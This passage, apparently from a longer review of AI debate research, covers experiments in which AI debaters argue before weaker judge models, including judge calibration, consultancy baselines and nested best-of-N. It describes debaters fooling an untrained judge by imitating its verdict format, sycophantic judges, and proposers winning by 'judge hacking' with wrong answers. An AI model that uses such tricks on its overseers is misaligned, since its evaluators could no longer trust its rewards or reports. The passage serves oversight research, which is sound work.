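The frozen-judge test required more tasks than Radhakrishnan had, preferably including some where the debaters were more capable than the judge and not just better informed. In the update, Radhakrishnan names the shortage of tasks and data as the biggest obstacle to further gains.

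## New York University, 2024: self-play against a judge trained on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues ran a test close to the one Radhakrishnan had proposed. They trained a judge model on human verdicts, then kept it fixed while the debaters trained against it. The judge never trained on these debaters' transcripts, so any rise in its accuracy had to come from better debating. The main difference from Radhakrishnan's plan was that the judge had been trained on the same kind of question as the debaters.

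The debater was Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Both are weak by the standards of 2026, but the experiment was the first to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. It also used human verdicts, unlike later training experiments such as the one by Kenton and colleagues.

The questions came from the hard half of QuALITY, and the judge could not see the story. Each debate had two turns. The debaters each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge model read all four speeches, with the two debaters in random order, and gave a probability for each answer.

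### Why the judge needed training

Khan and colleagues had already shown that GPT-4-Turbo could judge debates of this kind fairly well. Arnesen's group still fine-tuned it because it had two faults that matter more in training than in a one-off test.

One fault was poor calibration. A calibrated judge that reports 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time. The group wanted to use the judge's confidence as the debaters' reward, but GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when asked for a percentage. The probabilities it gave to the two debaters' names as its next word were no better, because they clustered near 0 and 1. If a judge is 99% sure after both a good speech and a mediocre one, the two speeches earn the same reward and the debater can't learn which was better.

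The other fault was sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the correct answer only half the time and had not yet been trained to persuade it. Sycophancy matters less in a debate, where the judge hears both sides, so it would have exaggerated debate's advantage over consultancy.

In preliminary experiments, the group also found some simple tricks that fooled the untrained judge. In one, the debater with the wrong answer began and ended each speech by restating the question along with its answer. In another, it finished with a line that imitated the judge's verdict format. Each trick raised the judge's error rate by ten percentage points, and neither worked after fine-tuning.

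The final judge trained on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. For each transcript, it learned to output the human judge's choice and confidence. Arnesen and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the choices were wrong. That seems low, since the human judges in the two studies were wrong in 12% to 16% of their main debates and 22% to 26% of their main consultancies. The judgments in the sample may have been more accurate than average.

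Many of the consultancy examples also had slightly mismatched speeches and verdicts. In those from Khan and colleagues, the judge model saw only the first round of speeches but had to reproduce the verdict of a person who had read three rounds. The group defended this on the grounds that later verdicts were more accurate, and that Khan and colleagues had found three rounds no more accurate than one.

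The group had correct answers for all these questions and tried training the judge on them in preliminary experiments, but human verdicts produced better calibration. This is probably because the human verdicts included confidence levels. When a person reports 60% confidence, the model can learn that the transcript leaves a lot of doubt, whereas training on an answer key treats every transcript as if it settled the question.

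After fine-tuning, the judge's next-word probabilities for the two names were well calibrated, and better calibrated than the percentages it wrote out. The group used the next-word probabilities as the reward.

### Learning to debate by imitation

Before self-play, the group trained Llama3-8B to imitate 2,574 existing debate speeches, using a version with an extended context window because the longest stories exceed 10,000 tokens. Of these speeches, 564 came from 97 debates between people, and the other 2,010 came from Khan and colleagues' strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32. Another 1,716 examples of ordinary instructions and responses kept the model from forgetting its other abilities. The group trained the consultant the same way on 2,530 consultancy speeches.

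This stage also required people to spend hours reading stories and writing the speeches that the model imitated. A count of human verdicts doesn't include those hours.

### Branching rollouts

The next stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to the same prompt, one of them better than the other. The group chose it over reinforcement learning algorithms because it is easier to set up and tune. To use it for debate, they needed pairs of speeches that differed in quality but answered the same prompt. They produced these with what they called branching rollouts:

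1. The program draws a question and makes one debater the target, say the one defending answer A.
2. The target writes two alternative opening speeches, and its opponent writes one. There are now two versions of the debate.
3. In each version, the target writes two alternative second speeches and the opponent writes one. There are now four complete transcripts.
4. The judge model reads each transcript and gives its confidence in A.
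5. Each second speech receives the confidence from its own transcript as its score. Each opening speech receives the average from the two transcripts that contain it.

Suppose the first opening leads to two transcripts in which the judge's confidence in A is 0.8 and 0.6, and the second leads to two in which it is 0.5 and 0.3. The openings score 0.7 and 0.4. The program obtains three preference pairs from the four transcripts: the two openings, the two speeches that followed the first opening, and the two that followed the second.

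It then repeated this with the other debater as the target. Each question therefore gave six pairs, and the 1,252 questions gave 7,512 pairs. The judge model had to read about 10,000 transcripts to score them.

Because both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, the debater learned how to argue for an assigned answer but not which answer to choose. Half of the pairs taught it to defend a wrong answer more convincingly, so it was not obvious in advance that judge accuracy would rise.

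### The modified loss

Ordinary DPO takes into account only which of two outputs is better. Arnesen's group also knew how much better it was, and they changed the method to use the size of the difference.

Let $x$ be the prompt, which includes the question, the story and any earlier speeches. Let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be the two speeches, with scores $C_0$ and $C_1$. The first step turns the scores into a target, the probability with which the model should prefer $y_0$:

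$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(C_0 - C_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly a difference in score affects the target. The group used 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy. With $\gamma = 7$, the two openings in the example, which are 0.3 apart, give a target of 89%. Two speeches only 0.01 apart would give 52%, which is almost no preference.

The model's own preference comes from how far training has shifted the probability of each speech:

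$$P_\theta = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes speech $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model, a fixed copy from before DPO. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.5, controls how close the model in training has to stay to the reference.

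Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[P\log P_\theta + (1-P)\log(1-P_\theta)\big] - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

where $y_w$ is the speech with the higher score. The part in square brackets is the cross-entropy between the two preferences, and it is smallest when $P_\theta = P$. The last term, with a small weight of $\alpha = 0.005$, is a supervised loss that makes the better speech more likely in its own right. (The paper prints this term as $\alpha\pi_\theta(y_w)$ but describes it as a supervised loss, which normally has the form given here.)

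The cross-entropy is lowest when the two preferences are equal. For speeches scored 0.2 apart, this happens when the odds of the better speech over the worse one are about 16 times what they were in the reference model. For speeches scored 0.01 apart, the factor is only 1.15. Ordinary DPO would set the target to 100% in both cases, so a difference that might be noise in the judge would push the model as hard as a real one.

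The group tried other ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward, including the logit that Radhakrishnan had used. Compared with plain confidence, the logit gives relatively more reward for making an already convinced judge more certain. After one round of training, the debater trained with the logit beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 71% of debates but won only 42% against one trained with plain confidence, so the group used plain confidence.

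The group ran two iterations. In the first, the imitation-trained model generated the debates. In the second, the newly trained model generated another 7,512 pairs, and the group started again from the imitation-trained model and trained it on all 15,024 pairs. The results below come from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in this last run.

### Stronger versions of consultancy

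The consultant trained in much the same way, with the judge's confidence as its reward but no opponent. Arnesen and colleagues call the original form single consultancy. They added two forms that use the same trained consultant but give the judge more information.

In ensembled consultancy, the judge gives two separate verdicts on each question, one after reading a consultancy for A and one after reading a consultancy for B, and the program averages them. Suppose a gullible judge gives A 80% after reading the case for A, and gives B 60% after reading the case for B. The second verdict implies 40% for A, so the average for A is 60%. Averaging cancels out the judge's tendency to agree with the speaker, so the result depends on which case was stronger.

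Double consultancy needs only one verdict, because the judge reads both sets of speeches together.

### The main results

The group tested the models on 433 questions, none about a story that appeared in the training transcripts. Radhakrishnan's random split may not have excluded such questions.

Training made the debaters much better at winning. The group held a tournament between checkpoints and used the results to calculate each model's chance of beating an average opponent. The imitation-trained model had a 31% chance, and the fully trained model had a 67% chance. In debates between the two, the fully trained model won 82.5% of the time.

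Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points over the same training (p < 10⁻⁶). The consultants also became more persuasive, and the share of verdicts in their favor rose from 36% to about half. But accuracy showed no clear trend under any of the three forms of consultancy.

The win rates correspond to a gain of about 260 Elo points, compared with roughly 100 for Radhakrishnan's Claude 2 debaters. Ratings from different tournaments are only loosely comparable, but the wider range of skill may partly explain why Arnesen's group found a trend in accuracy and Radhakrishnan didn't.

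The p-value, below 10⁻⁶, makes the result look more secure than it is. The four-point difference amounts to about 17 of the 433 questions. If each model had debated each question once, the difference would have a standard error of two or three points, and the p-value could not be nearly that small, so the calculation presumably pools many debates or checkpoints. The result is good evidence of a real trend on these questions, with this judge and this training run, but weaker evidence of what a second run or another set of stories would show.

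The lack of a trend for consultancy is also weaker evidence than it looks. The consultants' win rates spanned only about 14 points, against 36 for the debaters, so an effect of skill on accuracy would have been harder to detect. Accuracy didn't fall with more skilled consultants, whereas it did when Khan and colleagues selected consultants for persuasiveness. The judge in that earlier study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, and fine-tuning the New York University judge on human verdicts may have removed most of this tendency.

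The group also sorted the questions by difficulty. They let the imitation-trained debater choose which answer to defend, and counted a question as easy if the debater chose the correct one, which it did 66% of the time. The figures below are averages over all checkpoints.

| Protocol | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
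| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points. Ensembled consultancy beat single consultancy by four, which suggests that much of the benefit came from hearing a case for each answer. Double consultancy, which let the judge compare the two cases side by side, added three more. Debate beat double consultancy by the remaining two points, which therefore depend on training or writing against an opponent.

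Those two points came almost entirely from the hard questions, where debate was 3.7 points ahead of double consultancy, compared with 0.3 on the easy ones. Supporters of debate would hope for this, since an opponent should matter most when the truth is not obvious. But there were only about 147 hard questions, so 3.7 points amounts to five or six of them. The sorting into easy and hard is also crude. A model that knew the answer to a third of the questions and guessed the rest would choose correctly about 66% of the time, and half of its "easy" questions would be lucky guesses.

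The gains from debate training appeared in both groups of questions (p < 10⁻⁴ in each). Arnesen and colleagues take this as a mildly hopeful sign for stronger models, because a gain confined to easy questions would have suggested that debate helps only where it is least needed.

### What the debaters learned

The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitation-trained one. The consultant came to use 70% fewer quotations, although this trend was noisy and barely significant. It also became repetitive, with 98% of the quoted material in its second speech already in its first.

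The group's explanation is that a bare assertion looks worse next to an opposing speech full of evidence. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge never makes that comparison. If confident repetition persuades the judge as well as evidence does, training does not favor evidence, and a consultant can repeat a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

More quotation could explain much of the rise in accuracy. Khan and colleagues had found that their judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. If the trained debaters helped mainly by showing the judge more of the story, the improvement may not carry over to questions with no text to quote and no software to verify quotations. The group could have tested this explanation by holding the amount of quotation fixed, but they didn't report such a comparison.

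The researchers checked whether the debaters had merely learned the quirks of one judge. They had GPT-4o, a different model with no training as a judge, decide debates and consultancies by the same checkpoints. The debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. So what debaters learned about persuading the first judge also worked on the second, while some of what the consultants learned did not.

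This is useful but limited evidence against judge hacking. Both judges came from OpenAI and may share weaknesses that a debater could exploit. The narrow range of consultant win rates would lower their correlation whatever the consultants had learned. The check compares win rates, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o became more accurate as the debaters improved.

### Rebuttal made little difference

Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because an opponent can point out flaws that the judge would miss. The trained debaters did produce speeches that looked like refutations. In one published debate, they argue over whether a family is travelling together as missionaries who want to colonise planets or in the hope of making money. One debater quotes a character's plans for a "good-sized community", and the other quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. In the second turn,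 each says the other's argument is "based on a misinterpretation", so the judge learns little from the accusation.

To see whether second speeches mattered, the group trained separate models for single-turn debates, in which the debaters can't reply to each other. The judge was just as accurate as with two turns. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the debaters weren't meaningfully refuting each other or the judge wasn't using the refutations.

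The judge's training may have contributed. It was trained to imitate people who, in the study by Khan and colleagues, were no more accurate after three rounds than after one, so their verdicts provided little information about how much a good rebuttal should count.

The one-turn experiment also produced the clearest evidence that training against an opponent matters. With a single turn, debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge, which reads two speeches, neither written in reply to the other. The only difference is that, in training, debaters were rewarded for speeches the judge read alongside an opposing one, while consultants were rewarded for speeches it read alone. Judge accuracy was the same for both at the start. From halfway through training, it was higher for every debate checkpoint than for any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was statistically significant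 in all comparisons except those with the final consultancy checkpoint.

The opponent therefore seems to have improved the speeches during training, by making weak ones lose. This differs from the original argument for debate, in which the exchange itself exposes the lie. The effect is also small, and the exception is a problem because it is the final checkpoint, the consultant with the most training.

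The preliminary experiments further weaken the case for having an opponent. The group built 16 one-turn debaters from Llama 2 and Mixtral, two older open models, by varying the base model, the training data and the number of best-of-N samples. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill, as it had for Khan and colleagues. But it rose in nearly the same way under double consultancy, and the two protocols' overall accuracies did not differ significantly (p = 0.38).

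The two sets of results may be compatible. The preliminary debaters differed mostly in general ability, and only one of the four underlying models had gone through preference training. A more capable model will choose better quotations whether or not it has an opponent, which would improve results under both protocols equally. The later experiment used one base model and varied only the amount of training, which made the effect of competition easier to detect. If this is right, it also affects how to interpret the upward trend that Khan and colleagues found, since they too varied the base model and compared debate only with single consultancy.

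Later work on other tasks found rebuttal more useful, though not consistently. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a rebuttal round improved answers to programming problems and visual puzzles but made formal proofs worse. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round could make up for a weaker judge.

### A strong judge and a weak debater

Debate training is supposed to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger model, but in this experiment the judge was by far the more capable model. The debaters' only advantage was that they had read the story. The group chose this arrangement because they had found open models too unreliable as judges in preliminary experiments.

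An eight-billion-parameter debater may also be too weak to show how debate fails. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might find ways to confuse the judge, for example with long arguments containing a flaw that an honest opponent cannot point out briefly. They also note that access to a text may be a poor substitute for a difference in reasoning ability, and that other researchers had found debate less helpful outside reading comprehension.

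Another limit is that one of the two answers was always correct, so the judge never had to choose between two wrong ones. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael described that situation as an underexplored problem, since the judge's choice still has to push the model in the right direction.

### The number of human verdicts never varied

The group measured accuracy at different points in the debaters' training, but not for different numbers of human verdicts. Every result in the main experiment depends on a single judge trained on 1,611 verdicts. The experiment cannot show whether 400 verdicts would have worked as well or whether several thousand would have raised accuracy further. To find out, the group would have had to train several judges on different numbers of verdicts and run the debate training against each.

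The closest thing to such a comparison comes from the preliminary experiments, where fine-tuning the judge on human verdicts raised its accuracy from 69% to 74% on the debates of that time, averaged over all 16 debaters. Its Brier score (the average squared error, which is 0.25 for a judge that always answers 50%) fell from 0.29 to 0.17. The five-point gain in accuracy is about as large as the four points that debate training later added, although the debaters and the exact training data differed. This suggests that improving the judge deserved at least as much attention as improving the debaters.

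Once trained, the judge gave about 20,000 verdicts over the two iterations without any new human ones. Irving and colleagues had hoped that a limited supply of human judgment could support much more debating in this way. Accuracy rose by 4 points. The group believed that further training would raise it more, but they didn't test how long it would keep rising before the debates became too different from the transcripts the judge had learned from.

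In the same talk, Michael said that debate would probably need "a lot of humans in the loop" and an investment similar to what companies already put into RLHF. He also pointed out that the experiments so far had improved the supervisor's accuracy, while the aim is to improve the trained model's. Nobody measured whether Llama3-8B's own answers had improved. Kenton and colleagues later tested this directly by letting the model write its own solutions.

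## Stronger debaters when the judge can see the whole problem

Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but they tested this on tasks where the judge couldn't see the text, so a stronger debater could help just by quoting a better passage. When the judge already has all the facts, the debater has to help in another way, such as pointing out a mistake the judge would have missed.

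### Nine tasks at Google DeepMind, 2024

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two cases in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, two years before the Google DeepMind training paper that Kenton also led. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and every question had one correct and one wrong answer. Three tasks hid a text from the judge. Five hid nothing and covered school mathematics, formal logic, exam questions, graduate-level science and common misconceptions. The ninth included images, which the judge could also see.

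Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. All of them are far behind the models of 2026, so the scores are out of date.

Debate beat consultancy on the five text tasks that hid nothing. But consultancy, with its consultant wrong half the time, is an easy baseline to beat. The group also let each judge answer the questions directly, without any arguments, which was a harder test for debate:

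| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly, five text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro come closest to the situation debate is supposed to address, but these judges gained little or nothing. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training prepared them to answer questions rather than judge arguments, and suggest fine-tuning them on debates.

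The group rated five debaters in one-turn debates, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, to test whether stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. On the hidden-text tasks, accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo, though less than Khan and colleagues had found. On the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy changed little. Best-of-4 sampling seemed to raise a debater's rating, but it didn't make the judge significantly more accurate. The group called this a mildly negative sign for debate training, since best-of-N is supposed to imitate that training.

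However, this was not a good test of a weak judge, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was at least as capable as every debater it rated. A judge that can solve a problem alone doesn't depend much on who is arguing. The results were somewhat similar with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge, but only the Gemini 1.5 Pro debaters, with and without best-of-4, were clearly stronger than that judge.

Failed debates suggest another reason why stronger debaters might not help. The group examined 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made its own logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, so a better debater could have done little more.

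Kenton and colleagues also let the model choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the model convinced the judge about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the correct one. With an opponent, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the correct ones. The model chose correctly on 84% of the questions in the five text tasks where the judge could see the whole problem, so the weaker judges were more accurate overall if they went along with it. An opponent may still be useful in training, because a judge that goes along with everything gives the model no incentive to correct its mistakes.

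*Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa, 2024) repeated part of this work on school mathematics, with seven debaters and four judges. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat answering directly. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

The ratings in this replication are hard to trust, though. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last among the seven debaters, and GPT-4o as a judge ranked the older GPT-3.5 Turbo first. If the ratings partly measured which model's style a judge preferred, they would be weak evidence about the effect of better arguing.

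### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) returned to the question with much stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports their experiments on code and logic, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* later added mathematics. They used 976 competition programming problems for code and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 for logic. In each puzzle, a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

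A proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and says whether it agrees. The two then exchange further speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Unlike most earlier debaters, the critic doesn't have to oppose the proposer. The baseline is consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution.

Most of the solutions were correct, which makes plain accuracy misleading. If 70 out of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time. The group therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. The F1 score for one class is

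$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

For the class of correct solutions, $TP$ is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, $FP$ is the number of wrong ones it accepts, and $FN$ is the number of correct ones it rejects. For the class of wrong solutions, $TP$ is the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, $FP$ is the number of correct ones it rejects, and $FN$ is the number of wrong ones it accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

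The judge that accepts everything gets an F1 score of 0.82 for the correct class and 0 for the wrong class, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepted 65 of the 70 correct solutions and 15 of the 30 wrong ones would be right 80% of the time. Its F1 scores would be 0.87 for the correct class and 0.60 for the wrong class, for a macro-F1 of 0.73.

The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100. Each pairing lists the debaters' model first and the judge second.

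| Pairing | Task | Judge sees solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
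| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairings and made no detectable difference for the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depended on the judge's instructions. It fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, because the judge did better in consultancy. For the two pairings without a detectable gain, the data rule out a benefit larger than about three to five points, but not a smaller one.

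Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the Gemini pairing, for example, the judge accepted a wrong solution in 8.3% of all cases, down from 18.3%. In training, each of these errors would reward the proposer for a wrong answer.

In mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pairing and for gpt-oss. But all three judges scored 7 to 11 points worse with consultancy than with the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, debate did not help gpt-oss and made the smaller Qwen pairing worse. So the gpt-oss result shows that hearing one-sided advocacy harms this judge, but it gives little reason to add a debate.

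A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to macro-F1 because it can favor a judge that accepts and rejects equally often, even if the judge is guessing. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores 0.40. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect could explain only about one point of the larger Qwen pairing's 14-point gain on code. Accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points for the three pairings that gained on code and logic.

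Scores like these also depend on a reliable answer key. In the group's earlier experiments on another programming benchmark, judges who saw a debate accepted 90% of the solutions the benchmark marked wrong, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the solution. The group traced this to faults in the benchmark. An automated review found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks, such as tests that contradicted the instructions, so some of the solutions marked wrong were reasonable.

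### When the critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Both conditions held for the three pairings that gained on code and logic and failed for the two that didn't. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying solutions, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge. A large gap in problem-solving ability was not enough for debate to help. On code, the smaller Qwen debater solved 65% of problems on its own and its judge solved 52%, a wider gap than in the larger Qwen pairing, which did gain from debate.

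To measure checking, the group had Claude Opus read sampled transcripts and record whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. When a critic was present, the judges in the three successful pairings worked something out in at least 91% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In one of its debates, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when the input was zero. The judge replied that the program handled zero separately, which it didn't, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

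This explanation is still a hypothesis because there are only five pairings. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the data can't show whether both are needed. Also, no person checked Claude's labels for agreement.

The later post also casts doubt on how much the checking mattered. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably just approving the critic's opinion much of the time.

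If so, the experiment mostly shows that a weak judge does better by adopting a better classifier's answer. That works as long as the critic reports its answer honestly. The critic here had no reward for winning and could agree with the proposer. A critic trained to persuade the judge might be less reliable.

The group varied the judge but never compared several debaters with the same judge, so these results don't show a trend with debater strength. When the 122B model replaced the 35B model as judge of the larger Qwen pairing's programming debates, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt as well, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. The judge's score after a debate hardly changed, while its score after consultancy rose to nearly the same level. A critic of fixed ability therefore adds less as the judge improves,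 which fits the first condition.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings on code and logic, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Leaving them out cut the cost for the larger Qwen pairing from about 5.9 cents to 2.1 cents per problem. But the test only compared verdicts, so rebuttals might still be useful during training.

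### Nested best-of-N

None of these experiments measured whether the proposer's own answers would improve if it were rewarded for winning. *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, from a team at Arcadia Alignment and outside collaborators, estimated this without training anything. The method, nested best-of-N, optimises the proposer and the critic separately, so the effect of each can be measured:

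1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a question, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each.
2. The judge reads every solution with every one of its critiques and gives the probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, the program averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the critiques that lowered them most. This imitates a critic that picks the most damaging of $m$ critiques.
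4. The program compares the averages and gives more weight to the solutions with the highest ones. This imitates a proposer that picks the best of $n$ solutions.
5. Proposer accuracy is the total weight on correct solutions.

The weights come from a formula. Rank $N$ candidates from 1 (worst for the player choosing) to $N$ (best). If the player draws $n$ candidates at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, it keeps the one with rank $r$ with probability

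$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With two candidates and two draws, the better one is chosen with probability 3/4 and the worse one with probability 1/4. The following made-up example has two solutions with two critiques each. Each score is the judge's probability that the solution is correct.

| Solution | No critique | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Random critic | Best-of-2 critic |
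|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (correct) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Y (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A proposer choosing at random is right half the time. Without a critic, the judge prefers Y, the wrong answer, so a best-of-2 proposer chooses Y three times out of four and its accuracy falls to 25%. This is a small example of judge hacking, because the proposer wins more often by choosing the wrong answer.

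A random critic finds the flaw in Y only half the time, but that is enough to lower Y's average to 0.50, below X's 0.70. The best-of-2 proposer now chooses X three times out of four, and its accuracy is 75%.

A best-of-2 critic chooses the more damaging critique three times out of four. This gives Y $0.75 \times 0.20 + 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.35$. The gap between X and Y widens, but X was already ahead, so accuracy stays at 75%.

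Optimising the critic affects proposer accuracy only if it changes the ranking of X and Y. Suppose Y's two critiques had left it at 0.90 and 0.52. Y would average 0.71 with a random critic, just above X, but about 0.62 with a best-of-2 critic, just below X. Optimising the critic would then raise proposer accuracy from 25% to 75%.

### Adding a critic and optimising it

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and critiques, and the smaller open model Qwen3.6-35B judged them. The 28 questions were programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier and easier version of ARC-AGI-2), and theorems to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The group chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in at most 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement.

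Without a critic, optimising the proposer raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the programming problems, even though the judge accepted more solutions. Adding a critic countered the judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs, as in the example. The judge accepted fewer solutions, and more of the solutions the proposer chose were correct.

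To check whether the benefit came only from using more computation, the group let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debates used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

Optimising the critic made no detectable difference to proposer accuracy overall, but the effect varied between questions. It helped on five of the ten programming problems because the more damaging critiques contained a worked counterexample, which is strong evidence against a program. On another problem, even the best critiques did not contain one, and optimising the critic lowered accuracy.

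The estimates become noisier as optimisation increases, because they depend on fewer of the sampled critiques. The experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit. The critics were probably also weaker than they could have been. To save money, the group turned off Sonnet's private reasoning, so critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. The group thinks that by then the judge had reason to distrust the critics.

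A follow-up analysis posted below the article suggests why a critic helped even without optimisation. The unoptimised score already averages the judge's opinion over many critiques, which cancels out some of the judge's random errors. This averaging had a large effect, but choosing the most damaging critiques added little, except on the programming problems with a rebuttal. A training run that generates only one critique per solution would get a noisier reward, so it might not get the full benefit of an unoptimised critic.

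### From sampling to training

The group found broadly similar results with other debaters and judges and with 30 randomly chosen questions. The samples are still small and come from three kinds of task, all with answers that a computer can check. The method is also expensive: with 20 rebuttals to each critique, each question needed about 52,500 debater responses and cost roughly $500. The group used no human verdicts, and it used the answer key only to select questions and measure the results.

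The judge had to answer "yes" or "no" in a single token, without reasoning first, so that the program could read off a precise probability. A judge in real training would probably reason before deciding. When the group let the judge reason first on the programming problems, its accuracy without a critic improved, but the other results hardly changed.

The group regards success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. Calling it necessary seems reasonable for the proposer, because if choosing the solutions the judge likes best already makes answers worse, training on the same reward will probably make them worse too. It is less convincing for the critic, because training on thousands of problems might teach it to find counterexamples that appear in none of the 50 sampled critiques.

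Training could also make judge hacking worse than these experiments suggest. Best-of-N chooses among solutions to one question at a time, so the choice on one question doesn't affect the next. A model in training could learn to use a trick that fools the judge on every question.

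## Two 2025 experiments that set debate beside training on correct answers

Researchers have to optimise the same model with a judge's verdicts and with correct answers, then compare the results, to find out whether the verdicts can replace the answers as a training signal. Two groups came close to this in 2025. One evolved debating instructions either to win or to lead the judge to the correct answer. The other trained a weak model on correct answers and gave it debate transcripts as it learned. Neither group trained its debaters by self-play.

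### Evolving prompts to win or to be correct

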